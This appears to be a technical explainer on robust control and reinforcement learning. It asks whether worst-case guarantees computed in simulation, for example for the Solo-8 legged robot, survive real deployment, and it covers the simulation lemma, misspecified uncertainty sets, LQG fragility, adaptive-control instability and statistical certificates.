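# Do worst-case guarantees from simulation hold in real deployment?

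## What a worst-case guarantee from simulation promises

A worst-case guarantee from simulation is a claim that a controller will stay within a stated limit under every simulated condition in a chosen set. Engineers like such guarantees because simulated trials cost little and a simulated fall breaks nothing. However, someone has to choose the set, and it may not include the conditions the real machine operates under.

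The controller is a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses an action from what the system observes. A simulator is a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings respond to each action. In *KiRAS*, Wei, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for Solo-8, a 2 kg four-legged robot, on 4,096 simulated copies in parallel. They then ran the policy on the real robot without further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer.

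Wei and colleagues varied the simulated conditions instead of relying on a nominal model, which is a single best-guess simulator. The payload ranged from −0.5 to 0.25 kg (a negative payload means the body is lighter than expected), the ground friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25, and the delay before the motors act from 0 to 15 milliseconds. The policy issues 50 commands a second, so the longest delay takes up three quarters of the time between commands. They wanted a robot that walks well and weren't trying to prove a guarantee, but their ranges are a convenient example of an uncertainty set, meaning the collection of simulated conditions or models over which somebody claims a guarantee.

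### The worst-case value

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has states (the robot's posture and speed), actions (targets for the joints), a reward at each step, and transition probabilities P, which give the odds of each next state. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle those odds, whatever happened earlier. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, scores a policy π by its expected discounted return:

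V(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. For a safety limit, each run instead scores 1 if the robot stays up throughout and 0 if it falls, so V is the probability of staying up.

Each combination of payload, friction and delay fixes one P. The uncertainty set U contains the P for every combination in the ranges, and the worst-case value is the lowest score the policy reaches on any of them:

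V_U(π) = min over P in U of V(π, P)

Let P_real describe the real robot. If P_real is in U, then V(π, P_real) is at least V_U(π), because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any member. If P_real is not in U, the inequality may still hold, but the guarantee gives no reason to believe it does.

Engineers who estimate U from data can state a probability that the condition holds. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) proves that if the learned set contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value with at least that probability. The δ accounts for unrepresentative data but not for a model of the wrong form, because the theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the real system.

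A small example, adapted from one of Grand-Clément's, shows how a guarantee can stop holding. A robot has two gaits. Gait A finds good footing with probability p and otherwise slips, while gait B finds good footing with probability 1 − p. The robot earns 1 for good footing and 0 for a slip, and returns to its starting stance after either. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that always found good footing would score 4.74.

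| Policy | Values of p in the uncertainty set | Worst-case value | Score if p is really 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gait A | 0.8 to 1 | 3.79 | 2.37 |
| Toss a coin before every step | 0 to 1 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Toss a coin once; keep that gait if the footing was good, otherwise switch for good | 0 and 1 only | 4.29 | 2.37 |

The policy that always uses gait A has a decent guarantee over a narrow set of values of p, but it scores zero if p is really 0. Tossing a coin before every step is safe for any p, but it scores only half of what is attainable when p is 1. The policy that learns from its first step is the most worrying. It has the best guarantee in the table, but the engineer checked only the two ends of a range of p. The real p lies between them, and there the policy scores little more than half the guaranteed figure.

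### Three claims under one name

Computing a worst-case value is often hard. Grand-Clément shows that for a general uncertainty set, even deciding whether a fixed policy's worst case falls below a given number can be NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works on every instance. Engineers therefore often settle for weaker results, which have also come to be called guarantees.

In the strict sense, a worst-case guarantee is a proof that the robot stays up for every payload, friction and delay in the ranges, including combinations nobody simulated. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, says that formal verification tools provide guarantees this strong. One of its examples is ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. The workshop participants also say that the tools scale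 badly and that users have to make assumptions about the environment.

For a statistical certificate, the engineer instead runs the policy on randomly drawn combinations and bounds how often it would fail on further draws from the same distribution. A thousand independent draws without a fall put the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The robot could still fall every time on some combinations, provided the sampler rarely draws them. As *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out, bounding the violation rate over a distribution need not account for the worst case.

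A test that found no failure is weaker still. Falsification software searches for conditions that make the robot fall. Any fall it finds proves that the simulated robot can fall, but a search that finds none may have missed one. *Part-X*, which introduces an algorithm meant to fix this, describes existing falsification methods as best-effort because they give no assurance that failures are absent when the testing budget runs out. A report that a policy "passed every simulated scenario" is usually this kind of evidence, however many scenarios there were.

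### Training for the average, training for the worst

The two main ways of training a policy to cope with an imperfect simulator also differ in whether they target typical or worst conditions. Domain randomization trains the policy across simulators whose parameters the engineer draws at random from chosen ranges. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), defines the objective as the expected return over that distribution of parameters. Robust reinforcement learning trains the policy to do well on the worst models in the uncertainty set.

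The two objectives can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy for Solo-8 always stays up when the motor delay is below 14 milliseconds and always falls when it is longer. If delays are spread evenly from 0 to 15 milliseconds, it stays up in about 93 per cent of runs, but its worst-case success rate is zero. A stiffer, more cautious policy stays up in 90 per cent of runs at every delay. Domain randomization ranks the first policy higher, while robust reinforcement learning ranks the second higher. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a compromise called EPOpt, which optimizes the average over the worst-scoring fraction of a collection of models.

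Caution can reduce performance, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the engineer knows about the system. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared robust control with domain randomization on a standard problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. With little data, robust control did better because it could stabilize a system from coarse estimates. With plenty of data and a well-chosen sampling distribution, domain randomization improved at the best possible rate, while robust control could be needlessly conservative.

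Robust training tries to improve a policy's worst-case performance, but it does not by itself prove that this performance is good. Many methods train the policy against an adversary, a second learned program that picks difficult conditions, and this adversary can miss the worst ones. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, noted that such methods worked well in experiments but still lacked proofs that they converge to the optimal robust policy.

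Even a perfect adversary can use only the set of conditions it has been given. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* that if this set is too narrow, the policy remains vulnerable to reasonable conditions outside it, and if it is too wide, the adversary picks impossible tasks and the policy learns to be too cautious. In their example, an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and a robot penalized for failed attempts learns to hold back even when it could reach the bowl. They therefore penalize the adversary for choosing conditions in which no policy could reach a benchmark score. This narrows a set that is too wide, but it cannot add conditions that the simulator is unable to represent.

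Wang and Zou define the set differently. They start from the nominal transition probabilities and assume that at each step, with probability R, the next state may follow any distribution. Every model in this set lies within R of the nominal one in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The set can include effects that nobody specified, unlike ranges of payload and friction. It is also severe, because for a robot that acts 50 times a second, an R of 0.01 allows an arbitrarily bad jump about once every two seconds.

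### How the real system can lie outside the set

An uncertainty set that does not contain the real system is misspecified. The simplest case is a parameter outside its range. A 300-gram camera mounted on Solo-8 exceeds the 250-gram payload limit, and a wet floor may lower the friction coefficient below its 0.5 minimum. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that randomization can help when the real system falls within or near the trained variations. It is reasonable to expect a trained policy to work on nearby systems, but the worst-case inequality covers only systems inside the set. Extending it further requires a separate argument about distance from the set. This kind of error can at least be found by measurement, for example by weighing the camera.

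An unmodelled mechanism is worse because the simulator has no parameter for it, so no range can cover it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many. Links bend under load, though the simulator treats them as rigid. Gears have play. Battery voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of current, so the real joints deliver less torque than the simulated ones just when the policy requires the most. Domain randomization does not correct these omissions because it varies parameters within a fixed physics engine, whose structural assumptions may not match reality (*World Models*, 2026).

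*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes training a policy in simulation for Bolt, a two-legged robot. The researchers varied the robot's mass and inertia by 20 per cent either way and the ground friction from 0.4 to 1.5. Without an accurate model of friction inside the joints, the real robot collapsed immediately. Once they added joint friction to the simulator as another parameter with a range, the policy transferred. But they learned that joint friction mattered by working on the transfer to a real robot, and would not have learned it by widening the ranges for mass and ground friction.

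System identification, which estimates a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system, helps set parameter ranges far more than it helps identify unmodelled mechanisms. Muratore and colleagues caution that a simulator remains an approximation even when its parameters are very accurate. No one can compute from simulation alone how often an unmodelled mechanism will cause a failure, because every simulated run omits it.

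The real system can also fall outside the set because of its sensors. In Grand-Clément's formulation, the transition probabilities are uncertain but the policy receives the true state, whereas a real robot's policy receives only sensor readings. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore define a perception gap separately from the dynamics gap, using a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy receives the output of a sensor model instead of the state. The Solo-8 policy estimates the robot's body speed from its last few readings, so a sensor error of a kind the simulator never produced can make that estimate wrong even when payload, friction and delay are all in range. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that an unmodelled time offset between moving sensors can look like an error in their mounting positions, in which case an engineer might correct the mounting and leave the timing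 error in place.

Finally, the robot can leave the set after testing, as joints wear, batteries age, and temperature changes how parts behave. The proof will not show this change. Wang and Zou list this drift alongside simulator error as a reason why a policy's training and deployment environments differ.

### A limit that holds and a task that succeeds

A guarantee survives deployment if the limit it states still holds on the real system, even if the robot does its job badly. Suppose the guarantee is that Solo-8 stays up in at least 90 per cent of runs, and it manages 99 per cent in simulation and 92 per cent on real ground. The sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the real system, is seven points, but the guarantee has survived. If the limit concerned only falling, the guarantee would also survive if the robot lay down and did not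 move.

The reverse also happens. Some of the rival methods that Wei and colleagues tested in simulation produced policies that made the robot scramble over obstacles on its knees. This slightly raised the success rate but posed a serious risk to the hardware. Those policies would have scored higher on a count of successful crossings but failed a limit on knee contact.

Good performance on a robot also doesn't show that a guarantee held if nobody stated one. The real Solo-8 crossed soft ground and pitted grass, though the training terrains were flat ground, slopes, bars, gapped footholds and stairs. This is evidence that the policy is capable, but no one computed a worst-case value to compare the performance with.

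Where a limit does exist, what a real trial can show depends on the limit's form. A single fall refutes a guarantee that a robot never falls, but a limit on a rate is much harder to refute. Solo-8 climbed a 45-degree slope using its ordinary walk with a success rate of 0.84, which is 42 successes if the rate comes from 50 runs. If someone had guaranteed a success rate of at least 90 per cent and the true rate were exactly that, 50 runs would still produce 42 or fewer successes about one time in eight.

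## Mathematical bounds when the real system lies outside the assumed set

Mathematicians have bounded how much a policy's score can fall as the real system moves further outside the uncertainty set, and one of these bounds cannot be tightened. The bounds extend a guarantee beyond the set, but they depend on how far the real system lies from it, which nobody can learn from simulation alone. Control theorists have also found designs that fail when the real system differs from the model by less than 0.1%.

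### Computing the worst case inside the set

Such a bound starts from the worst-case value, so the engineer has to compute that first. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) showed how to do it with what researchers now call the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the best worst-case score that any policy can achieve from state s, U(s,a) is the set of next-state distributions that the engineer allows after action a in state s, and the sum averages V over the next states s′. An imaginary adversary picks the worst distribution in U(s,a) after each action, and the policy picks the action that does best against it. To evaluate a fixed policy, the engineer drops the maximum and uses the policy's own action.

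V appears on both sides, so a computer solves the equation by starting from any guess, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 passes reduce it to under a hundredth of its original size. The minimum is often easy to compute too. If U(s,a) contains every distribution within total variation distance R of the nominal one, the adversary moves R of the probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one.

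The method requires the set to be rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair, and at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state but may have to link its choices for different actions in that state. Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption under which the step-by-step method works.

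Solo-8's parameter ranges are not rectangular, because a robot that is heavy in one posture is heavy in all of them. Suppose a robot has to walk up a slope and down again. With a heavy payload, it falls in 10 per cent of runs, always on the way up. With a light payload, it also falls in 10 per cent of runs, but always on the way down. It therefore completes 90 per cent of runs with either payload. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose the heavy payload for the climb and the light one for the descent, which lowers the worst-case completion rate to 81 per cent.

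The 81 per cent is still a valid guarantee because the larger set includes both of the original models, but it is more cautious than necessary. It also covers a cargo that shifts during the run, which the original set did not. Hwang and Hong (2023) note in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* that if a policy always responds to a given state in the same way, also letting the adversary revise its choices over time does not make the worst case any worse.

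A worst-case guarantee doesn't cover a real system outside the assumed set, and experiments with robust planners don't always test that case. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) gave its planner a wrong probability of slipping, but chose the radius of the set so that it contained the right one. It also allowed no next state that had zero probability in the nominal model. Experiments of this kind can show that a planner copes with errors within the set, but not what happens when the error is larger or when the real system does something the simulator never does.

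### The simulation lemma

The standard bound on the cost of a model error is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 while studying how learning programs should explore. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that for every state and action two models' next-state distributions differ by at most d in total variation. Then the scores of any one policy on the two models differ by at most

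γd / (1 − γ)²

The proof is short. Let P and Q be the two models, V_P and V_Q the policy's scores on them, and Δ the largest difference between those scores over all starting states. The immediate reward is the same in both models, so the difference comes from what follows:

V_P(s) − V_Q(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − Q(s′)] V_P(s′) + γ Σ Q(s′) [V_P(s′) − V_Q(s′)]

In the first sum, the models place at most d of the probability differently. Every score is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this changes the average by at most d/(1 − γ). The second sum is an average of score differences, none of which exceeds Δ. Therefore Δ ≤ γd/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the bound.

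The lemma extends a worst-case guarantee beyond its set. If the real system lies within d of some model in U, the policy scores at least V_U(π) on U and loses at most the amount above on the way to the real system:

V(π, P_real) ≥ V_U(π) − γd / (1 − γ)²

The possible loss grows quickly with the length of the task. With γ = 0.99, the maximum score is 100, and a d of just 0.01 allows a loss of 99.

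Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found where the proof is wasteful. It lets the two models disagree about a fresh d of the probability at every step, so over a long run the total disagreement can exceed 100 per cent. They tracked the overlap instead, meaning the share of probability on which the models still agree. At each step at least a fraction 1 − d of the overlap survives, so after t steps it is at least (1 − d)^t. This gives a bound of

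γd / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γd)]

which is just under 50 in the example above, instead of 99.

They also proved that no tighter bound is possible knowing only d. Their proof uses two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives none. In the first model, the system stays in the rewarding state forever. In the second, it moves to the zero-reward state with probability d per step and never returns. The difference in score between the two models equals the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from training better simulators, because sharper analysis of the gap will not help.

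### A robot that falls

A robot that falls and cannot get up is very close to Lobel and Parr's example. Suppose it falls with probability p at each step and must stay up for 100 steps, which is two seconds at Solo-8's 50 commands a second. The engineer assumes p is at most 0.001, so the guaranteed probability of staying up is 0.999 to the power 100, or about 0.905.

The score here is 1 for staying up and 0 for falling, with no discounting. A discrepancy of d in one step changes the probability of any outcome by at most d, so over 100 steps the simple bound on the loss is 100d. The overlap bound is 1 − (1 − d)^100.

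| Real p | Distance d outside the set | Actual survival | Simple bound | Overlap bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.819 | 0.805 | 0.810 |
| 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.606 | 0.505 | 0.575 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.366 | 0.005 | 0.310 |
| 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.133 | below 0 | 0.052 |

If p is really 0.005, the original guarantee of 0.905 is far too high, but the extended bounds of 0.505 and 0.575 hold. At 0.01, the simple bound is almost zero, while the overlap bound stays fairly close to the true value. The overlap bound is not exact because it assumes that every extra fall happens in a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

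The simple bound is much weaker for longer tasks. Over one minute, or 3,000 steps, it guarantees nothing once d exceeds about 0.0003, even if the policy never falls on any model in the set.

The engineer also has to measure the real system to know d. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) makes this somewhat easier with a version of the lemma that uses the average discrepancy over the states and actions the policy encounters in the simulator, though this doubles the constant. A simulator for a walking robot can then model swimming badly without weakening the bound. The engineer still has to measure how the real robot behaves in the states the policy does encounter.

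Total variation is also a strict measure for machines that move smoothly. If the simulator puts a foot down at exactly 10 centimetres and the real foot lands at 10.1, the two distributions have no outcome in common and d is 1, although the robot may walk just as well. Asadi and colleagues (2018), cited by Lobel and Parr, instead assumed that nearby states lead to nearby next states. Bounds of that type depend on whether errors grow or shrink. Suppose every step adds a new error of 1 millimetre. If the existing error shrinks by 10 per cent per step, the total never exceeds 1 centimetre. If it grows by 10 per cent per step, the bound after 100 steps is about 138 metres, too large to be useful for a cat-sized robot. The policy partly determines which case applies, because good feedback shrinks errors. SPiDR, a method for safe transfer to hardware, builds an allowance for model error into the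 cost limit used in training.

### Sets that miss the truth without breaking the limit

The simulation lemma treats every discrepancy between the simulator and the real system as if it did as much harm as possible, but some discrepancies do no harm. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) proves that a guarantee can hold even when the uncertainty set does not contain the real system.

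Let V̂ be the policy's worst-case score from each state, as computed from the set. Their condition is that in every state s, with a the policy's action there,

min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) V̂(s′) ≤ Σ p_real(s′) V̂(s′)

In words, the real next state must be at least as good on average as the adversary's choice, as measured by V̂. If this holds in every state, replacing the adversary's distribution with the real one for a single step cannot lower the score. Repeating the replacement at every step gives the policy's real score, which is therefore at least V̂. Any set that contains p_real meets this condition, but so do many sets that exclude it.

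Suppose the falling robot's simulator keeps it in the middle of a path, while the real robot drifts to one side with probability 0.2 per step because one motor is slightly weak. No model in the set includes any drift, so d is at least 0.2 and the simulation lemma gives no useful bound over 100 steps. Suppose also that the robot is as safe at the side of the path as in the middle, and that its real probability of falling is 0.0005 per step wherever it is. Drifting then doesn't lower V̂, and the real robot falls less often than it would under the adversary's model. Petrik and Russell's condition therefore holds, and so does the guarantee of 0.905.

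If the path runs along a ledge, the same drift is dangerous. Suppose the worst-case chance of survival at the side is half that in the middle. Relative to the middle, the average value of the real next state is then 0.7995 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.90, whereas the adversary's choice gives 0.999. The condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds, although d has not changed. Distance from the set is a poor guide to harm unless the engineer also knows the direction of the error.

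Petrik and Russell wanted to build smaller sets from data. The usual method draws a region around the observed frequencies that is large enough to contain the true probabilities with, say, 95 per cent confidence. These regions can be very large. For a model with two states (up and fallen) and one action, the standard formula they quote requires about 2.5 million steps of data, or 14 hours of walking at 50 steps a second, to estimate the distribution to within 0.001 in total variation. But if the robot walks for 3,000 steps, or one minute, without falling, elementary statistics is enough to show with the same confidence that its probability of falling is below 0.001 per step.

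Their method, RSVF, starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible models expressing the engineer's beliefs before seeing data. It updates the prior with the data, then looks for a small set that meets the condition above with the required probability for the value functions that matter. In a test with a single decision and a target of 95 per cent confidence, the guarantees from conventional regions never failed over 200 simulated datasets, so they were more cautious than requested. RSVF's guarantees were tighter and failed about 5 per cent of the time, as intended. In two larger problems, none of the robust methods ever failed, which suggests that even RSVF was too cautious there.

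However, in the single-decision test Petrik and Russell drew the true model from the same prior that they gave to the method, so the prior had to contain the true model even though the set did not have to. An unmodelled mechanism would be missing from both. An engineer who has only a simulator also cannot check the condition, because it includes p_real.

### Computing with a stand-in set

Sometimes the algorithm uses a different set from the one the engineer specified. In *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017) studied algorithms that can run a simulator but cannot read its transition probabilities. These algorithms must be robust over a region around those probabilities without knowing where its centre is.

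Problems arise when a simulated probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the simulated robot falls with probability 0.001 per step, and the engineer wants to allow for errors of up to 0.01 either way. The intended set stops at zero because a probability cannot be negative. The program doesn't have access to the nominal value of 0.001, so it cannot compute where to cut off the region. Roy and colleagues use the whole region, which includes an impossible probability of −0.009.

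They then bounded the damage. Let β be the largest distance from any point in the stand-in set to the nearest point in the intended one, adding up the differences for all next states. If γ(1 + β) is below 1, their robust version of Q-learning (a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state) converges to values whose error is at most a fraction

ε = γβ / [1 − γ(1 + β)]

of the largest correct value. In the falling example β is 0.018, because the probability of falling is off by 0.009 and the probability of staying up is off by the same amount. With γ = 0.9 the error is at most 19 per cent. With γ = 0.99 the condition fails and the theorem guarantees nothing.

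When β is zero the method converges to the exact answer, but this requires every nominal probability to be far from 0 and 1 relative to the size of the region. This is rarely true in robotics, where most postures cannot be reached in a fiftieth of a second and so have a probability of zero. Wang and Zou object that the condition rules out the discount factors close to 1 that engineers use, and that the stand-in set is no longer centred on the simulator. Their algorithm avoids both problems by using a set whose worst case it can estimate from single samples.

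Hwang and Hong add that both kinds of set include absurd events, such as a gust carrying a drone to the other side of the map instead of a nearby position. They therefore allow only next states that the nominal simulator can produce from the current one. This makes the policy less cautious, but it also removes the main advantage of Wang and Zou's set, which is protection against events that the simulator never produces.

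The theorem of Roy and colleagues concerns a mismatch between two sets around the simulator. To get a guarantee for a real robot, the engineer still has to assume that the robot lies in the intended set.

### Designing for what happens outside

So far the engineer has chosen a policy using only the assumed set, then asked what happens outside it. In two approaches from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, the engineer also accounts for behaviour outside the set when choosing the policy.

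Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed the first, globalized robust optimization. The engineer picks an inner set in which the limit has to hold exactly and a larger set of everything physically possible. Outside the inner set the limit may give way, but only in proportion to the distance:

cost(x, z) ≤ limit + α × distance(z, inner set), for every physically possible z

Here x is the design, z is the true value of the uncertain parameters, and α is the rate of deterioration the engineer will accept. If α were zero, the strict limit would apply to every physically possible value of z. *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) explains that ordinary robust optimization does not account for what happens when parameters leave the assumed set.

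Two hypothetical walking policies have failure rates that depend on how far the payload's mass is from its nominal value. Policy A fails in 2 per cent of runs at the nominal mass, plus 0.1 percentage points for every gram of error. Policy B fails in 4 per cent, plus 0.02 points per gram. If the uncertainty set allows errors of up to 20 grams, the worst cases are 4 per cent for A and 4.4 per cent for B, so ordinary robust optimization chooses A. But with an error of 100 grams, A fails in 12 per cent of runs and B in 6 per cent. A globalized design that limits failures to 5 per cent inside the set, and lets that limit rise by α = 0.03 points per gram outside it, would reject A and accept B.

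Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou proposed the second approach, robust satisficing, which does away with the inner set. The engineer names an acceptable target τ, and the method finds the design with the smallest k for which

cost(x, z) ≤ τ + k × size of the deviation z, for every possible z

The number k is the design's fragility. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes the difference from ordinary robust optimization as specifying an acceptable loss instead of a radius. This is often easier, since a customer may know that a 5 per cent failure rate is tolerable without knowing how large the payload error could be. With a target of 5 per cent and payload errors of up to 300 grams, A has a fragility of 0.09 points per gram and B about 0.017, so the method again selects B.

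Researchers have since adapted both ideas to other kinds of uncertainty. In *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework*, Ding, Huang and Wang (2020) measure the distance between probability distributions instead of parameter values. In a portfolio problem, their designs were less conservative than ordinary robust ones. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) presents an algorithm that learns from trials and repeatedly picks the action with the lowest estimated fragility. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), the deviation is the difference between the predicted and actual values, and the fragility is zero if some decision meets the target for every possible outcome.

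With these designs, performance degrades more gradually when a known parameter falls outside its expected range. But the engineer must be able to compute the cost for every z in the outer set. If the simulator has no parameter for joint friction, no z represents it, so neither α nor k limits how much joint friction can degrade performance.

### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

A small discrepancy can also cause complete failure. The best-known example comes from linear-quadratic control, where the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. When the controller can measure the whole state exactly, the optimal design is robust and remains stable, for instance, if the motors deliver only half of their nominal force or if the feedback signal lags by up to 60 degrees of an oscillation. Engineers call these tolerances the gain margin and the phase margin.

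Most real controllers have only noisy measurements. The optimal design then adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by running a copy of the nominal model and correcting it with each measurement. Engineers call the combination LQG. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this design has no guaranteed margins.

Doyle proved this with an unstable system that has two states, one input and one measurement. The filter predicts the effect of every command assuming the motors have exactly their nominal strength. If they are slightly stronger, the measurements differ from the prediction. The filter multiplies the difference by its gain h, the controller multiplies the resulting estimate by its gain f, and the new command goes back through the same motors. In Doyle's example, the loop becomes unstable if the motors exceed their nominal strength by more than a fraction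 1/(fh). With moderate settings, f and h are both about 4.2, and the tolerance is 5.6 per cent. Both gains rise when the designer assumes stronger disturbances and penalizes errors more heavily. When each gain is 33.7, the tolerance is 0.09 per cent, and higher gains can make it arbitrarily small.

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) analyzes a version in discrete time, as used by digital controllers. The optimal controller is stable only if motor strength is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its nominal value, so motors just 0.1% stronger than nominal would destabilize it. A learning program that found the true optimum would produce the same fragile controller, and running more simulations of the nominal model would not help.

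This doesn't contradict the simulation lemma. The lemma assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor below 1, but the quadratic cost of an unstable system grows without limit. The lemma correctly implies that a motor that is 0.1 per cent too strong makes hardly any difference over a few steps, but the damage accumulates over a long run.

Control engineers responded by making the model error part of the design problem. Loop transfer recovery adjusts the filter to regain some of the stability margins that the filter removed, while H-infinity control limits how much the loop can amplify a disturbance in the worst case. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that every LQG design tolerates some model error, and that below a threshold the extra cost grows only with the square of the error. This is consistent with Doyle's result that no single margin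 covers all designs, because the threshold depends on the system and can be tiny. An engineer can compute the margin for a given design, and should do so before trusting a good simulated score.

### Adaptive controllers and unmodelled dynamics

Letting the controller correct its model while it runs works well if some setting of the model's parameters matches the real system. If none does, more data doesn't remove the error. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) bounds a learner's regret, its total shortfall compared with the best policy, over K attempts at a task. Apart from factors that depend on the task's length and the model's complexity, the bound grows as √K + Kζ, where ζ measures how badly the best available model fits the situations the policy meets. When the bound is divided by K to give the average regret per attempt, the first term shrinks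 toward zero as K grows, but the second stays at ζ.

For adaptive controllers, the consequences can be worse than a constant shortfall. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that these controllers would eventually perform as well as if they had known the system's parameters from the start. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) explains that the proofs assumed the real system belonged to the model set, so that its equations were no more complex than the designer supposed. Egardt (1979), Rohrs and colleagues (1981), and Ioannou and Kokotovic (1983) then gave examples in which violating the proofs' assumptions made the controller unstable.

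A simple system of the kind Rohrs and colleagues used illustrates the mechanism. A quantity x grows at a rate of 1 per second when left alone, and the controller pushes back with a force θx. In the nominal model, any θ above 1 makes the system stable, so a larger θ seems harmless. An adaptive controller compares x with the desired response and adjusts θ as long as there is an error. In the nominal model, the error decays to zero and θ settles.

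Now suppose that the motor takes about a tenth of a second to respond, which the model omits. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) gives a formula for the value of θ above which such a lag makes the system unstable. For a typical lag of this size, that of a critically damped motor with a natural frequency of 10 radians per second, the value is 16.2. Because of the lag, the controller can never follow a fast command exactly. The adaptation can keep raising θ in response to the remaining error until θ passes 16.2 and the system becomes unstable, whereas it would have stayed stable with θ fixed at 2.

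Many theorists replied over the next two decades. According to Hussain and colleagues, most of the results were qualitative or held only near a particular operating point, and they often required commands that varied enough to keep the parameter estimates accurate. Hussain and colleagues instead cap θ. They prove that x stays within finite bounds for any bounded command and any starting point, provided that the system would be stable with θ held at the cap and a few technical conditions hold. In the example, a cap of 5 is well above the useful value of 2 and well below 16.2. They state that Rohrs and colleagues' original counterexample also meets the stability conditions for a suitable cap.

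The proof has a new uncertainty set, containing all the lags that are harmless at the cap. A slower motor's lag could fall outside it. Finite bounds also do not imply good performance, since x may stay finite while following its command badly.

Later results have the same form. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) uses the small gain theorem, under which a feedback loop of two stable parts is stable if together they shrink any signal that travels around it. The type of adaptive controller studied there therefore tolerates unmodelled dynamics that are weak enough. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends the idea to nonlinear systems with random noise, and proves stability as long as the unmodelled part stays below a threshold. When the model is a neural network, a larger network may fit the real system better and leave less unmodelled,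 but it can also react more sharply to small changes in its input, which lowers the threshold.

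## Statistical guarantees from randomly sampled simulators

An engineer who cannot compute a policy's worst case can still get a statistical certificate by running the policy on many randomly drawn simulators and counting the failures. This works for robots of any complexity, but adding runs doesn't extend the certificate to situations the simulators cannot produce. Theorists have proved that training on random simulators can yield a policy that does well on the real system, but their main results assume that the real system behaves exactly like one of those simulators.

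### Counting clean runs

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of simulated runs. The probability that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). If p is larger than ln(1/δ)/N, this probability is below δ. After N runs without a failure, the engineer can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

p ≤ ln(1/δ) / N

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so 3,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. The confidence applies to the method, not to the individual policy. A policy that fails in more than 0.1 per cent of runs has less than a one in 20 chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

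*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) also covers tests in which some runs fail. For example, three failures in 3,000 runs give a bound of about 0.26 per cent on the failure probability. The formula does not depend on the number of joints or the physics of contact, so it works equally well for a walking robot, a soft gripper or a simulator that is itself a neural network. Engineers often call certifying a particular controller this way statistical model checking.

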